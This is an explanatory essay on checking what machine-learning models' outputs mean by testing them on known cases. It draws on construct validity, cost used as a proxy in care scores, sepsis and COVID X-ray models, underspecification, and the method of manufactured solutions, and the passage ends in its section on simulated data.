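# Checking what a model's numbers mean by testing it on cases with known answers

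## What does a model's number claim, and what would make the claim true?

Testing a machine-learning model on known cases can show what its numbers mean. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has worked out from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. The model takes an input, such as a patient's medical record, and returns an output, often a number. A known case is an input whose correct output someone has established without using the model or its training labels. Laboratories check a new balance in the same way, by putting a certified one-kilogram weight on the pan and reading the display.

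This check matters because a model can return believable numbers and do well on standard tests while computing something other than what its designers intended. American health systems use models' numbers to choose patients for extra care, and school districts use them to rate teachers. We can't tell whether such a number is right until we specify what quantity it should represent. Psychologists faced this problem with their own tests decades ago, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

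### One number from start to finish

Care management programmes give extra resources to patients with complex health problems. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) examine the score that many of these programmes use to choose whom to enrol. Managers would like to know how much each patient would benefit. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the score's designers assume that the patients with the greatest need for care will benefit most. Need for care is then the intended quantity, which is what the designers want the score to represent. Social scientists call it a construct because nobody can observe it directly.

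Health systems have billing records, so many of the models use the cost of care as a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for the intended quantity. A computer fits a function that predicts future costs from past records. The function gives each patient a score, and the programme enrols people with high scores.

Each step can go wrong. Patients who need care may not benefit from the programme, because it may have nothing to offer for their condition. The gap between need and cost is more serious, because cost depends on access to care as well as on health. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model, in work that Jacobs and Wallach recount, and found that Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs did not have comparable health. Only 18% of the patients the model marked for enrolment were Black, although one might have expected the opposite pattern given the racial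 health disparities in the United States.

Even a sensible proxy, such as income, can be measured wrongly. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income from the wages that arrived in a one-month window, whose start depended on the date of the claim. Human Rights Watch reported that a worker paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and would lose benefit as a result.

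The fitted function may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the designers meant the model to use. The last step, from score to enrolment, adds an assumption about where the cut-off should fall.

### What held-out testing measures

The usual check on a model covers only the middle of this chain. Developers set some of the records aside, fit the function on the rest, and compare its outputs with the labels in the part they held out. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what they learn by doing so. Take a model f, inputs x with recorded labels y, and a rule ℓ that turns each discrepancy into a penalty. The held-out error is the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the held-out records. It serves as an estimate of the expected error,

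R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

which is the average penalty over an endless supply of new records from the same population. The estimate is a good one if the developers kept the held-out records away from the model, if the records are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice.

This is a strong result, because a model that has merely memorised its training records will fail the test. But the Y in the formula is the recorded label. In the care example Y is cost, and need appears nowhere in the formula or the conditions, so a low held-out error is evidence that the function predicts cost.

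An invented example shows that a held-out test can rank the wrong model first. Two patients have the same need, but one receives $10,000 of care in a year and the other, who lives far from any clinic, receives $7,000. A model that predicts both bills exactly has an error of zero. A model that gives patients with equal need the same figure will be off by at least $1,500 on average. The test therefore ranks the first model higher, even though the second is better for ranking patients by need. More records of the same kind would only make the test's ranking firmer.

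### A stopped thermometer

If a nurse uses a clinical thermometer stuck at 37.0 °C to check a hundred people for fever, and two of them have one, it gives the right yes-or-no answer ninety-eight times. Its accuracy, the closeness of its answers to the true ones, therefore looks excellent. Its reliability, the agreement between repeated measurements of an unchanged thing, is perfect. But it has no validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports reading a number as the intended quantity, because its reading doesn't change with temperature. Testing it on two known cases, a glass of cold water and a cup of warm tea, would reveal the fault within a minute.

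Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not systematic error. Jacobs and Wallach write each measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. If the errors tend to fall on one side of zero, the average approaches a different value. For example, Toma and colleagues found that both men and women overstate their heights on dating websites, men more often and by more, and averaging any number of profiles would not remove that overstatement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as judges, treats random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity.

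Value-added models, which rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, can produce unreliable scores. One such model gave Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. But even if he had scored 6 both times, the agreement would not have been evidence that the model measured teaching.

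### Order, probability, amount and effect

How much an error matters depends on what the instrument is used for. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is unreliable for diagnosing a fever, but it can still show which of two patients is hotter. Similarly, care scores of 0.8 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben could rank the two correctly even if both numbers are inaccurate.

The weakest claim one can make with these scores is about order, for example that Ann needs more care than Ben. Squaring Ann's 0.8 and Ben's 0.4 gives 0.64 and 0.16, which doesn't change the order. To check the claim, a tester needs only pairs of patients where it is clear who needs more care.

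A score meant as a probability must meet a stricter condition. If 0.8 is the chance that a patient will enter hospital within a year, then about 80 of every 100 patients with that score should do so. Squaring the scores would break this match. The tester needs groups of patients to check it, because one patient may stay well even if 0.8 was right.

Someone else might read 0.8 as an amount, such as 0.8 hours of nursing a day, which is twice what Ben needs. Testing this reading requires cases with a measurement in the same units, and the size of each error now matters.

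The remaining claim is that enrolling Ann will do more good than enrolling Ben. Even if the score is right about the order and amount of need, this claim can be false if the programme cannot relieve Ann's illness. It is the hardest claim to check because Ann either enters the programme or stays out, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A programme that allocates places by predicted cost relies on this claim, but its evidence supports a different one.

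The same distinction applies to the scores models get on tests. ImageNet is a benchmark, a shared test with a public ranking, in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Recht and colleagues collected a new set of pictures using the original method and ran well-known models on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the old pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The ImageNet scores could therefore still be used to say which model was better, but the error rates could not be quoted as facts about image classification in general.

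### What would make the claim true?

Psychologists faced this question in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. An employer who only wants to predict job performance can easily check a test by correlating its scores with later performance. For a trait such as anxiety, there was no comparable standard to check scores against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) described what could be used instead.

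They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. As a statement about sweat, this needs no defence. But if somebody says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, another explanation has to be considered, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Other correlations can help decide between the two. If the test measures anxiety, scores should also correlate with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and with muddled thinking under electric shock, and in the example they do, at 0.45 and 0.55. If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with social class and career aims, but those correlations are negligible. One can then fairly safely reject ambition as the explanation.

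Another check is to compare groups that ought to differ. Thurstone and Chave tested a questionnaire on attitudes to the church by comparing church members with people who did not go. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if the two groups had scored alike, there would have been serious reason to doubt the questionnaire. They add that a perfect split between the groups would also be suspicious. Some people attend out of habit and some believers stay at home, so a questionnaire that separated the groups perfectly would probably be measuring attendance rather than attitudes. To apply their approach to models, a tester would work out from theory which known cases should differ and roughly by how much. The tester would also collect cases of very different kinds, since ten successes on near-identical cases are little more evidence than one.

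A measure can be better than the known answers first used to test it. People took the thermometer seriously at first because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. Its readings then proved more consistent than the sense of touch, and a theory of heat explained why, so people stopped treating touch as the standard for judging the thermometer.

Cronbach and Meehl also remarked that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", never the test itself. Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service made this the centre of his account. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he treats validity as a property of what the scores mean, which depends on the people and the setting as well as on the questions. He had already described validity in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) as a matter of degree, which new findings can raise or lower. He names two threats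 to validity. A test may cover too little of the construct, or its scores may vary with something outside the construct. For instance, poor readers lose marks on a test of subject knowledge if the questions are hard to read, and stray clues in the wording let others answer correctly without knowing the subject. Distance from a clinic distorts the care score in the same way that difficult wording distorts the test score.

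Michael Kane turned the idea into a procedure, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt. The user of a score writes down every inference between the score and the conclusion, lists the assumptions under each, and looks for evidence for and against them. One bad inference can undermine the conclusion. On this approach, passing a known-case test supports only the inferences it tests. For example, testing a score on patients where everyone agrees who is sicker helps check the inference from score to order of need, but not the inference from need to enrolment.

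Messick also counted the social consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" then covers two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it. The objection is persuasive for known cases, because they can establish a good deal about what a score means without showing that its use is justified. For example, a score could measure need very accurately in a programme that helps nobody.

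*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler standard, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the outcome. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat expands mercury. On this view, validation should study how the attribute affects the outcome, and the correlations with other attributes that Cronbach and Meehl emphasized matter much less. Comparing churchgoers with everyone else would not meet the standard, because the groups may also differ in age and upbringing. A tester would want pairs of cases that differ only in the attribute, and would then want to know how that difference changed the output.

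If the causal condition were the only requirement, however, the care score would seem to pass, because illness raises costs and so variations in need do cause variations in predicted cost. But access causes them as well. A tester therefore has to look for Messick's second threat by adding the opposite pair of cases, in which access changes and need does not. In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues develop the causal view further and argue against current guidelines that tie validity to the interpretation of scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka see no need to choose between the causal view and Kane's, since the first is about what validity is and the second is about how to argue for it. That seems right for designing tests, because a tester can use the causal view to help choose which cases to build and Kane's procedure to work out which conclusion they bear on.

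### How validity reached machine learning

Little of this had entered computer science when Jacobs and Wallach wrote their paper. They observed that computer scientists concentrate on predicting unseen data and tend to treat a construct and its measure as the same thing. They gathered seven aspects of construct validity from several disciplines. Scores should look plausible, cover the construct, agree with established measures of it, not correlate with measures of unrelated constructs, predict related facts, and fit known hypotheses. Someone should also examine the consequences of using the scores.

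The related facts that a number must predict have to come from outside the model, so this requirement differs from held-out testing. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing predicted costs with patients' health, which the model did not include. Agreement with other measures can also mislead if they share a flaw. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, but that agreement would not reveal that arrests include false ones and miss crimes that lead to none. Known cases taken from arrest records would have the same flaw.

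*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to tests of the models themselves. It distinguishes a measurement, such as a system answering 15 of 20 Mathematical Olympiad problems, from an evaluation that interprets the result in context and from a claim based on that evaluation. Olympiad results are reasonable evidence that a system can also solve textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence of human-level reasoning, which also includes common sense and adaptability. The further a claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues also argue against discarding a benchmark because it doesn't fully measure the construct in its title, since it may still support a narrower claim.

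Freiesleben and Zezulka break the gap into separate inferences: from the held-out records to their population, from there to other benchmarks, and from benchmarks to the task people have in mind. The last inference is shaky on ImageNet because of how the pictures are labeled and scored. Each picture has one label, although by one estimate about a fifth of them have several plausible ones. To compensate, the scoring allows a model five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full credit, while one that answers with two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the mailbox and sign are in the picture.

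Poor scores need to be interpreted with the same care. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how 15-year-olds were faring, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These scores would show that nobody can predict such outcomes only if the survey had recorded the features that matter, and if the models were varied enough and the families numerous enough for a better prediction to have shown up.

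## How can a model give plausible numbers while solving a different problem?

Many functions can reach the same low held-out error, so a model can predict its labels well while computing something its designers didn't intend. This can happen in at least four ways. The label may differ from the intended quantity. The inputs may reflect what someone already suspected about the case. An irrelevant feature of the inputs may correlate with the label. Finally, many functions may perform equally well in training, in which case the one the developers get depends on chance.

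### Predicting cost instead of need

The problem with the care score discussed earlier was its label. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients who had the same score, and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness.

This can happen even if the model makes no mistakes about cost. If a patient needs care worth N in a year and receives a share a of it, the bill is C = aN, and a model that predicts every bill perfectly returns aN. Suppose a is 1 for people with easy access to care and 0.8 for people with poor access, and a programme enrols everyone with a predicted bill of at least $8,000. Someone with easy access qualifies by needing $8,000 of care, but someone with poor access must need $10,000. The programme therefore excludes people with poor access who need between $8,000 and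 $10,000 of care, while enrolling equally sick people with easy access.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, about 2.6 times as many Black patients would receive it.

Comparing predicted bills with actual bills separately for each group could have found nothing wrong. The remedy is to train the model on a label closer to illness. Obermeyer and colleagues warned that a convenient proxy that seems to work well can be an important source of bias in many other settings.

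### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model meant to warn staff before a patient developed sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

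Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple meaning:

AUROC = P(score of a patient with sepsis > score of a patient without it),

where someone picks both patients at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.63, substantially less than Epic had reported. It raised alerts on 18% of all patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

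Some of the disagreement was about labels. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong given that definition. The inputs were a separate problem. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids, and these orders go into the record that supplies the model's inputs. Antibiotics were among the model's predictors, so its score could go up because a doctor was already worried, and a standard evaluation would count the resulting alert as a successful prediction.

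Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They took 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and used the highest score each patient had received before a chosen moment, then moved that moment earlier. They counted a score of 6 or more, the hospital's own threshold, as an alert.

| Scores used | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
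|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model ranked patients no better than chance in the last row, which is the one that matters for a warning system. The middle row is a less fair test than it looks. It used only scores from before the onset of sepsis, but in 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had already ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first blood culture, the AUROC fell to 0.53, but with scores from before the first fluids it was still 0.61. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

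The drop may also have occurred because prediction is harder early in a stay. The records of sepsis patients held a median of 22 clinical orders when staff first acted and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model over the same change. So a good part of the fall may have nothing to do with doctors' suspicions, and only the remainder suggests their influence. The researchers attributed the result to a combination of both effects.

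According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published positive effects on patients. This doesn't contradict the Michigan result, because an alert might help by getting a team to act on a suspicion that one of its members already has. That would be evidence about the effect of alerts, but hospitals had bought the score as a forecast.

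### The revised sepsis model

All of this concerns the first version of the model. Epic released a second version in 2022. It is built from decision trees, and hospitals can train it further on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

The new version does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The AUROCs were only slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90, on the test that the first version had failed, which uses only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. When the model correctly flagged a patient before the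 staff did, its median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems.

One weakness of that study is that staff could see the new model's alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, requires both. The alert would then have helped to create the label used to count it as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the rate of sepsis diagnoses had not changed after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

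Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the model silently at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, so that no clinician saw a score. Over 198,494 encounters, its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3. This did not fall when they kept only the scores from before cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate test. That may mean the model still benefits from doctors' suspicions. However, a measure that depends on how common sepsis is among the patients compared also rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the restriction probably changed the mix of patients.

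The choice of patients affects these numbers more than readers might expect from the headline figure. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank them below the seriously ill, which raises its AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

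A model's measured performance also depends on how its predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Tufts Medical Center, reports a test of the new version, without local training, on 31,951 stays. With one score per stay, the method most studies use, the AUROC was 0.86. For patients with sepsis, this method takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and so discards any earlier false alarms. For the others, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but their stays are usually short (median under five hours), which leaves little time for a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

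Tests elsewhere that scored each prediction separately gave higher figures, 0.84 at Mass General Brigham and 0.75 to 0.85 in the four-system study. Those hospitals had trained the model on their own records and calculated the figure differently, so the gap has no single obvious cause. Even so, the hourly count is closer than the one-score-per-stay count to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert as it comes.

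None of these studies can assess the case that hospitals would most like to catch, sepsis that goes unnoticed and untreated, because Sepsis-3 counts such a patient as not having sepsis. The timing of the label is also doubtful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and, on average, wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the labelled onset time. A warning two hours ahead of the label could therefore be five hours late by their judgement. There is good evidence that the second version does more than repeat doctors' orders, but it still relies on a proxy that depends on what doctors do.

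### Reading the scanner instead of the lungs

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of studies presented models that detected the disease on chest X-rays, often with very high scores. Many of these models were trained on collections in which the COVID-19 images came from different places than the others. Hospitals differ in their machines, settings and the marks they put on films, so a model trained on such a collection can get almost every answer right by recognising where an image came from.

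DeGrave and Janizek, working with their adviser Su-In Lee, checked whether this had happened. They first built a model representative of the published ones. Then, as Physics World reports, they made small adjustments to it to produce hundreds of models, which they ran on thousands of X-rays. The models did worse on images from new sources. This was a warning, but the drop could have had another cause, such as differences between the patients. So the researchers looked for the features that the models were using. One feature they suspected was an arrow on the image, which has nothing to do with the lungs. Later work on the same task showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can also serve as shortcuts.

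These models probably did little direct harm. At least one of them, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The episode is now of interest mostly because so many groups made the same mistake at once. Shortcuts also occur outside medical imaging. For example, some models have scored well on questions about pictures without receiving the pictures.

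Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 of which show pneumonia. Staff take a portable scanner to patients too ill to walk, so it produced 95% of the pneumonia images and 5% of the healthy ones. A fixed scanner produced the rest.

| | Portable scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 475 | 25 |
| No pneumonia | 25 | 475 |

A model could ignore the lungs and detect only which scanner made the image, answering "pneumonia" for the portable scanner and "healthy" for the fixed one. It would be right on the 475 pneumonia images from the portable scanner and the 475 healthy images from the fixed one, and wrong on all 50 images where the pairing is reversed. Its accuracy would be 95%, which a hospital would probably consider good.

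Now suppose the developers collect more held-out images from the same hospital. The staff use the same two scanners in the same way, so the expected accuracy is still 95%. The typical sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 new images and about 0.07 points with 100,000. With more images, the developers can be more confident in the 95% figure, but they learn nothing about how the model reaches it.

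A model that does examine the lungs but makes mistakes on 5% of images, whichever scanner took them, also scores 95%. On the 50 images where scanner and illness disagree, however, it gets about 47 or 48 right, while the scanner model gets none. Those images were already in the hospital's files, and anyone who sorted the results by scanner would find the fault. But they would have to suspect the scanner first, and somebody would have to have recorded which one took each image. If the portable scanner had taken every sick image and no healthy ones, as was nearly the case in many of the COVID-19 collections, there would be no mismatched images to check.

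### When is a shortcut harmless?

Which problem a model solves may not matter if it keeps giving right answers. Many useful predictions rely on correlations that nobody understands, and a hospital that gets 95% accuracy may not care how the model achieves it.

Such numbers are correct for some purposes. Suppose the hospital wants to know how many pneumonia patients it had last month so it can plan its beds. The scanner model labels all 500 portable images "pneumonia", and this matches the true total of 500 cases because its 25 false alarms cancel its 25 misses. The monthly count will stay about right as long as staff keep using the scanners in the same way and the mix of patients doesn't change. Similarly, the care score suits an insurer setting aside money for next year's bills, who needs a prediction of cost that reflects differences in access.

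A shortcut is harmless when its relation to the answer stays stable wherever people use the model, the user needs only the prediction, nobody acts on the prediction in a way that changes the relation, and the user can accept the remaining mistakes. The pneumonia model fails the last condition when people use it to decide whom to treat. The 25 sick people it misses were all well enough to go to the fixed scanner, and it will miss such people every time.

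A change of setting can break the first condition. Let p be the share of sick patients whom a hospital scans with the portable machine and q the share of healthy ones. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the scanner model's accuracy is

½p + ½(1 − q).

At the original hospital, the accuracy is ½(0.95) + ½(0.95) = 0.95. At a field hospital that has only portable scanners, p and q are both 1 and the accuracy is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. At a hospital that uses its portable scanner mostly for patients recovering from surgery, p is 0.3, q is 0.6 and the accuracy is 0.35. The original hospital could get the same result by buying more portable scanners, even if its patients didn't change.

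Even within one hospital, a shortcut can fail when the model is put to a different use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, and the ink showed in the photographs. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so the most accurate possible model of those records would have to use the ink. But a clinic wants the model's answer before the doctor has decided, when there is no ink. Epic's first sepsis model had the same problem. It described completed hospital stays well, but the information it relied on was missing when a warning would have been useful.

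### Many functions with the same score

With surgical ink, the training data favour the shortcut, so any model that fits them well will tend to use it. Developers who train a second model in the same way should expect the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues described a different situation, in which the data don't strongly favour any one function. Many functions have nearly the lowest expected error, but only some of them compute the intended quantity. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many such functions, all doing equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns may depend on details that nobody meant to matter.

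Their simplest example comes from the study of epidemics. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. If N is the population, S the number still susceptible and I the number infected, then

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D.

Early on, almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early infection counts can determine this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day, and β = 0.7 with D = 2 gives the same rate, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

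The two pairs give very different forecasts. In this model the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD is the number of people whom one case infects at the start. The first pair has R = 3 and a peak of about 30%, or 30,000 people in a town of 100,000. The second has R = 1.4 and a peak of about 4.5%, or 4,500 people in the same town. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the computer happened to start its search. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

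Large networks have millions of adjustable numbers where this model has two, so they have more ways to give plausible numbers while solving a different problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They scored almost the same on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. A larger system, trained beforehand on 300 million images, was much more accurate, but its results still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary pictures and 1.9 points when the contrast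 was altered.

Accuracy falls on average because the pictures are harder, which is a familiar problem. The spread in accuracy between the copies shows underspecification. If the training data had determined how to handle pixelated pictures, all 50 copies would have handled them about equally well.

A medical example in the same paper is more worrying because a clinic would hardly notice the change involved. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. When they tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data, the AUROCs varied more than on the standard test set. Small samples vary more, and the new camera supplied only 287 images against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that sample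 size was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in calibration on the new one, so a hospital comparing their held-out scores would have had no reason to prefer either.

Chance can also determine how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to score how similar two sentences are. Every version's scores correlated well with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then tested whether "a doctor is walking" scored as more similar to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". The two scores should be equal, but for many professions they differed, and the difference tended to follow the share of women in the profession. Its correlation with that share was 0.3 in some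 versions and 0.7 in others. The versions had the same network design and training text, so neither made the shortcut inevitable.

The problem can also occur without a neural network. Genetic risk scores are usually simple weighted sums, but many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a developer can swap one for another without affecting the score's accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure this way, using data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. The scores were about equally accurate on other British participants, but their accuracy varied widely on participants of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two results was 0.135, so for participants of other backgrounds, choosing the score that did best on British participants would have been little better than choosing one at random. Similarly, a neural network can predict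 orbits accurately without computing Newton's law of gravitation.

DeGrave and his colleagues trained hundreds of COVID-19 models instead of one because a single model might have been unusually good or bad by luck. Variation between training runs also weakens the argument that a shortcut is harmless. A hospital may have used a model for years without trouble, but if the developer retrains it with a new seed, the new copy can have the same held-out score and a different weakness. Any test of how the model behaves on a new camera, or on patients whose illness and scanner don't match, has to be run again on the new copy.

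## Where do known answers come from, and how far can they be trusted?

Every test on known cases needs answers that don't come from the model or its training labels. Testers get them from mathematics, simulations, experiments, reference books and experts. These sources differ in cost and in how they mislead.

### Exact solutions

Engineers who simulate heat or airflow use programs that solve differential equations approximately, and they need to know whether a program contains a mistake. Some equations have known exact solutions, and comparing the program's output with one takes almost no effort. However, *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) points out that the available exact solutions cover only a small part of what the programs are for. Many of these solutions are simple because some terms of the equation are zero. Some early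 claims about the accuracy of commercial flow programs relied on solutions in which the terms for how a moving fluid carries things along were all zero, so a program could have had those terms wrong and still passed.

The method of manufactured solutions avoids this by working backwards. The engineer chooses a solution first and then alters the problem so that the chosen solution is exactly right. Take a thin metal rod of length 1 whose ends stay at room temperature. Let u(x) be how much warmer than the room the rod is at position x, and let S(x) be the rate at which a heater warms it there. In suitable units, the steady temperature satisfies

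−u″(x) + u(x) = S(x).

The first term describes heat spreading along the rod, and the second describes heat escaping into the air.

Suppose the engineer chooses u(x) = sin(πx), which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Its second derivative is −π² sin(πx), so the left side of the equation becomes π² sin(πx) + sin(πx). The heater must therefore supply

S(x) = (π² + 1) sin(πx).

A rod heated in this pattern has the temperature sin(πx), regardless of what any program returns. The engineer now gives the program S but not u. The program places points a distance h apart along the rod, replaces u″(x) with [u(x + h) − 2u(x) + u(x − h)]/h², and solves for the temperature at each point. In theory, the error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to h², so halving h should divide the error by about four.

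The table gives the error in the middle of the rod, where the right answer is 1. The last column gives the error for a program that has −u where it should have +u.

| Distance h between points | Error of the correct program | Error with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.208 | 0.553 |
| 1/4 | 0.048 | 0.298 |
| 1/8 | 0.012 | 0.243 |
| 1/16 | 0.003 | 0.230 |

The correct program's error falls by a factor of about four each time, while the faulty program's error levels off. Running the faulty program only once, with h = 1/4, would not have been enough to identify the fault, because the engineer might have blamed the error of 0.298 on the coarse spacing. *OpenSBLI* (2016), which presents software that automatically writes flow-simulation programs, describes the same sequence of finer and finer grids. Its developers used an algebra program to derive the source term, since doing this by hand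 becomes tedious when an equation has many terms.

Salari and Knupp write in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the method can catch any coding mistake that changes the rate at which the error shrinks. Their blind tests also revealed some kinds of mistakes that the method can't expose, such as one that slows the program but doesn't change the error. The chosen solution also has to involve every part of the program. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), about a plasma simulation program, therefore recommends solutions that vary in time and in every direction of space.

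These tests don't check whether the equation describes the real rod. If the rod also loses heat by radiation and the equation leaves that out, a program can pass every test and still give the wrong temperature. The same manufactured cases can be used to test a neural network trained to replace the solver, but the results are harder to interpret. There is usually no theory of how fast the network's error should shrink, and the network may do badly on a heating pattern only because its training data included nothing similar.

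### Simulated data

Many programs estimate a hidden quantity from noisy data. For example, a program might use the first few weeks of case counts to estimate how fast a disease spreads. Nobody knows the true rate in a real epidemic, but a tester can create a planted case by choosing a rate and simulating an epidemic with it. The tester then knows the right answer and can check whether the program recovers it.

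One planted case proves little. If a program's ranges should contain the true value 95% of the time, a correct program will still miss once in 20 tries on average, while a faulty program that always gives a far too wide range will never miss.

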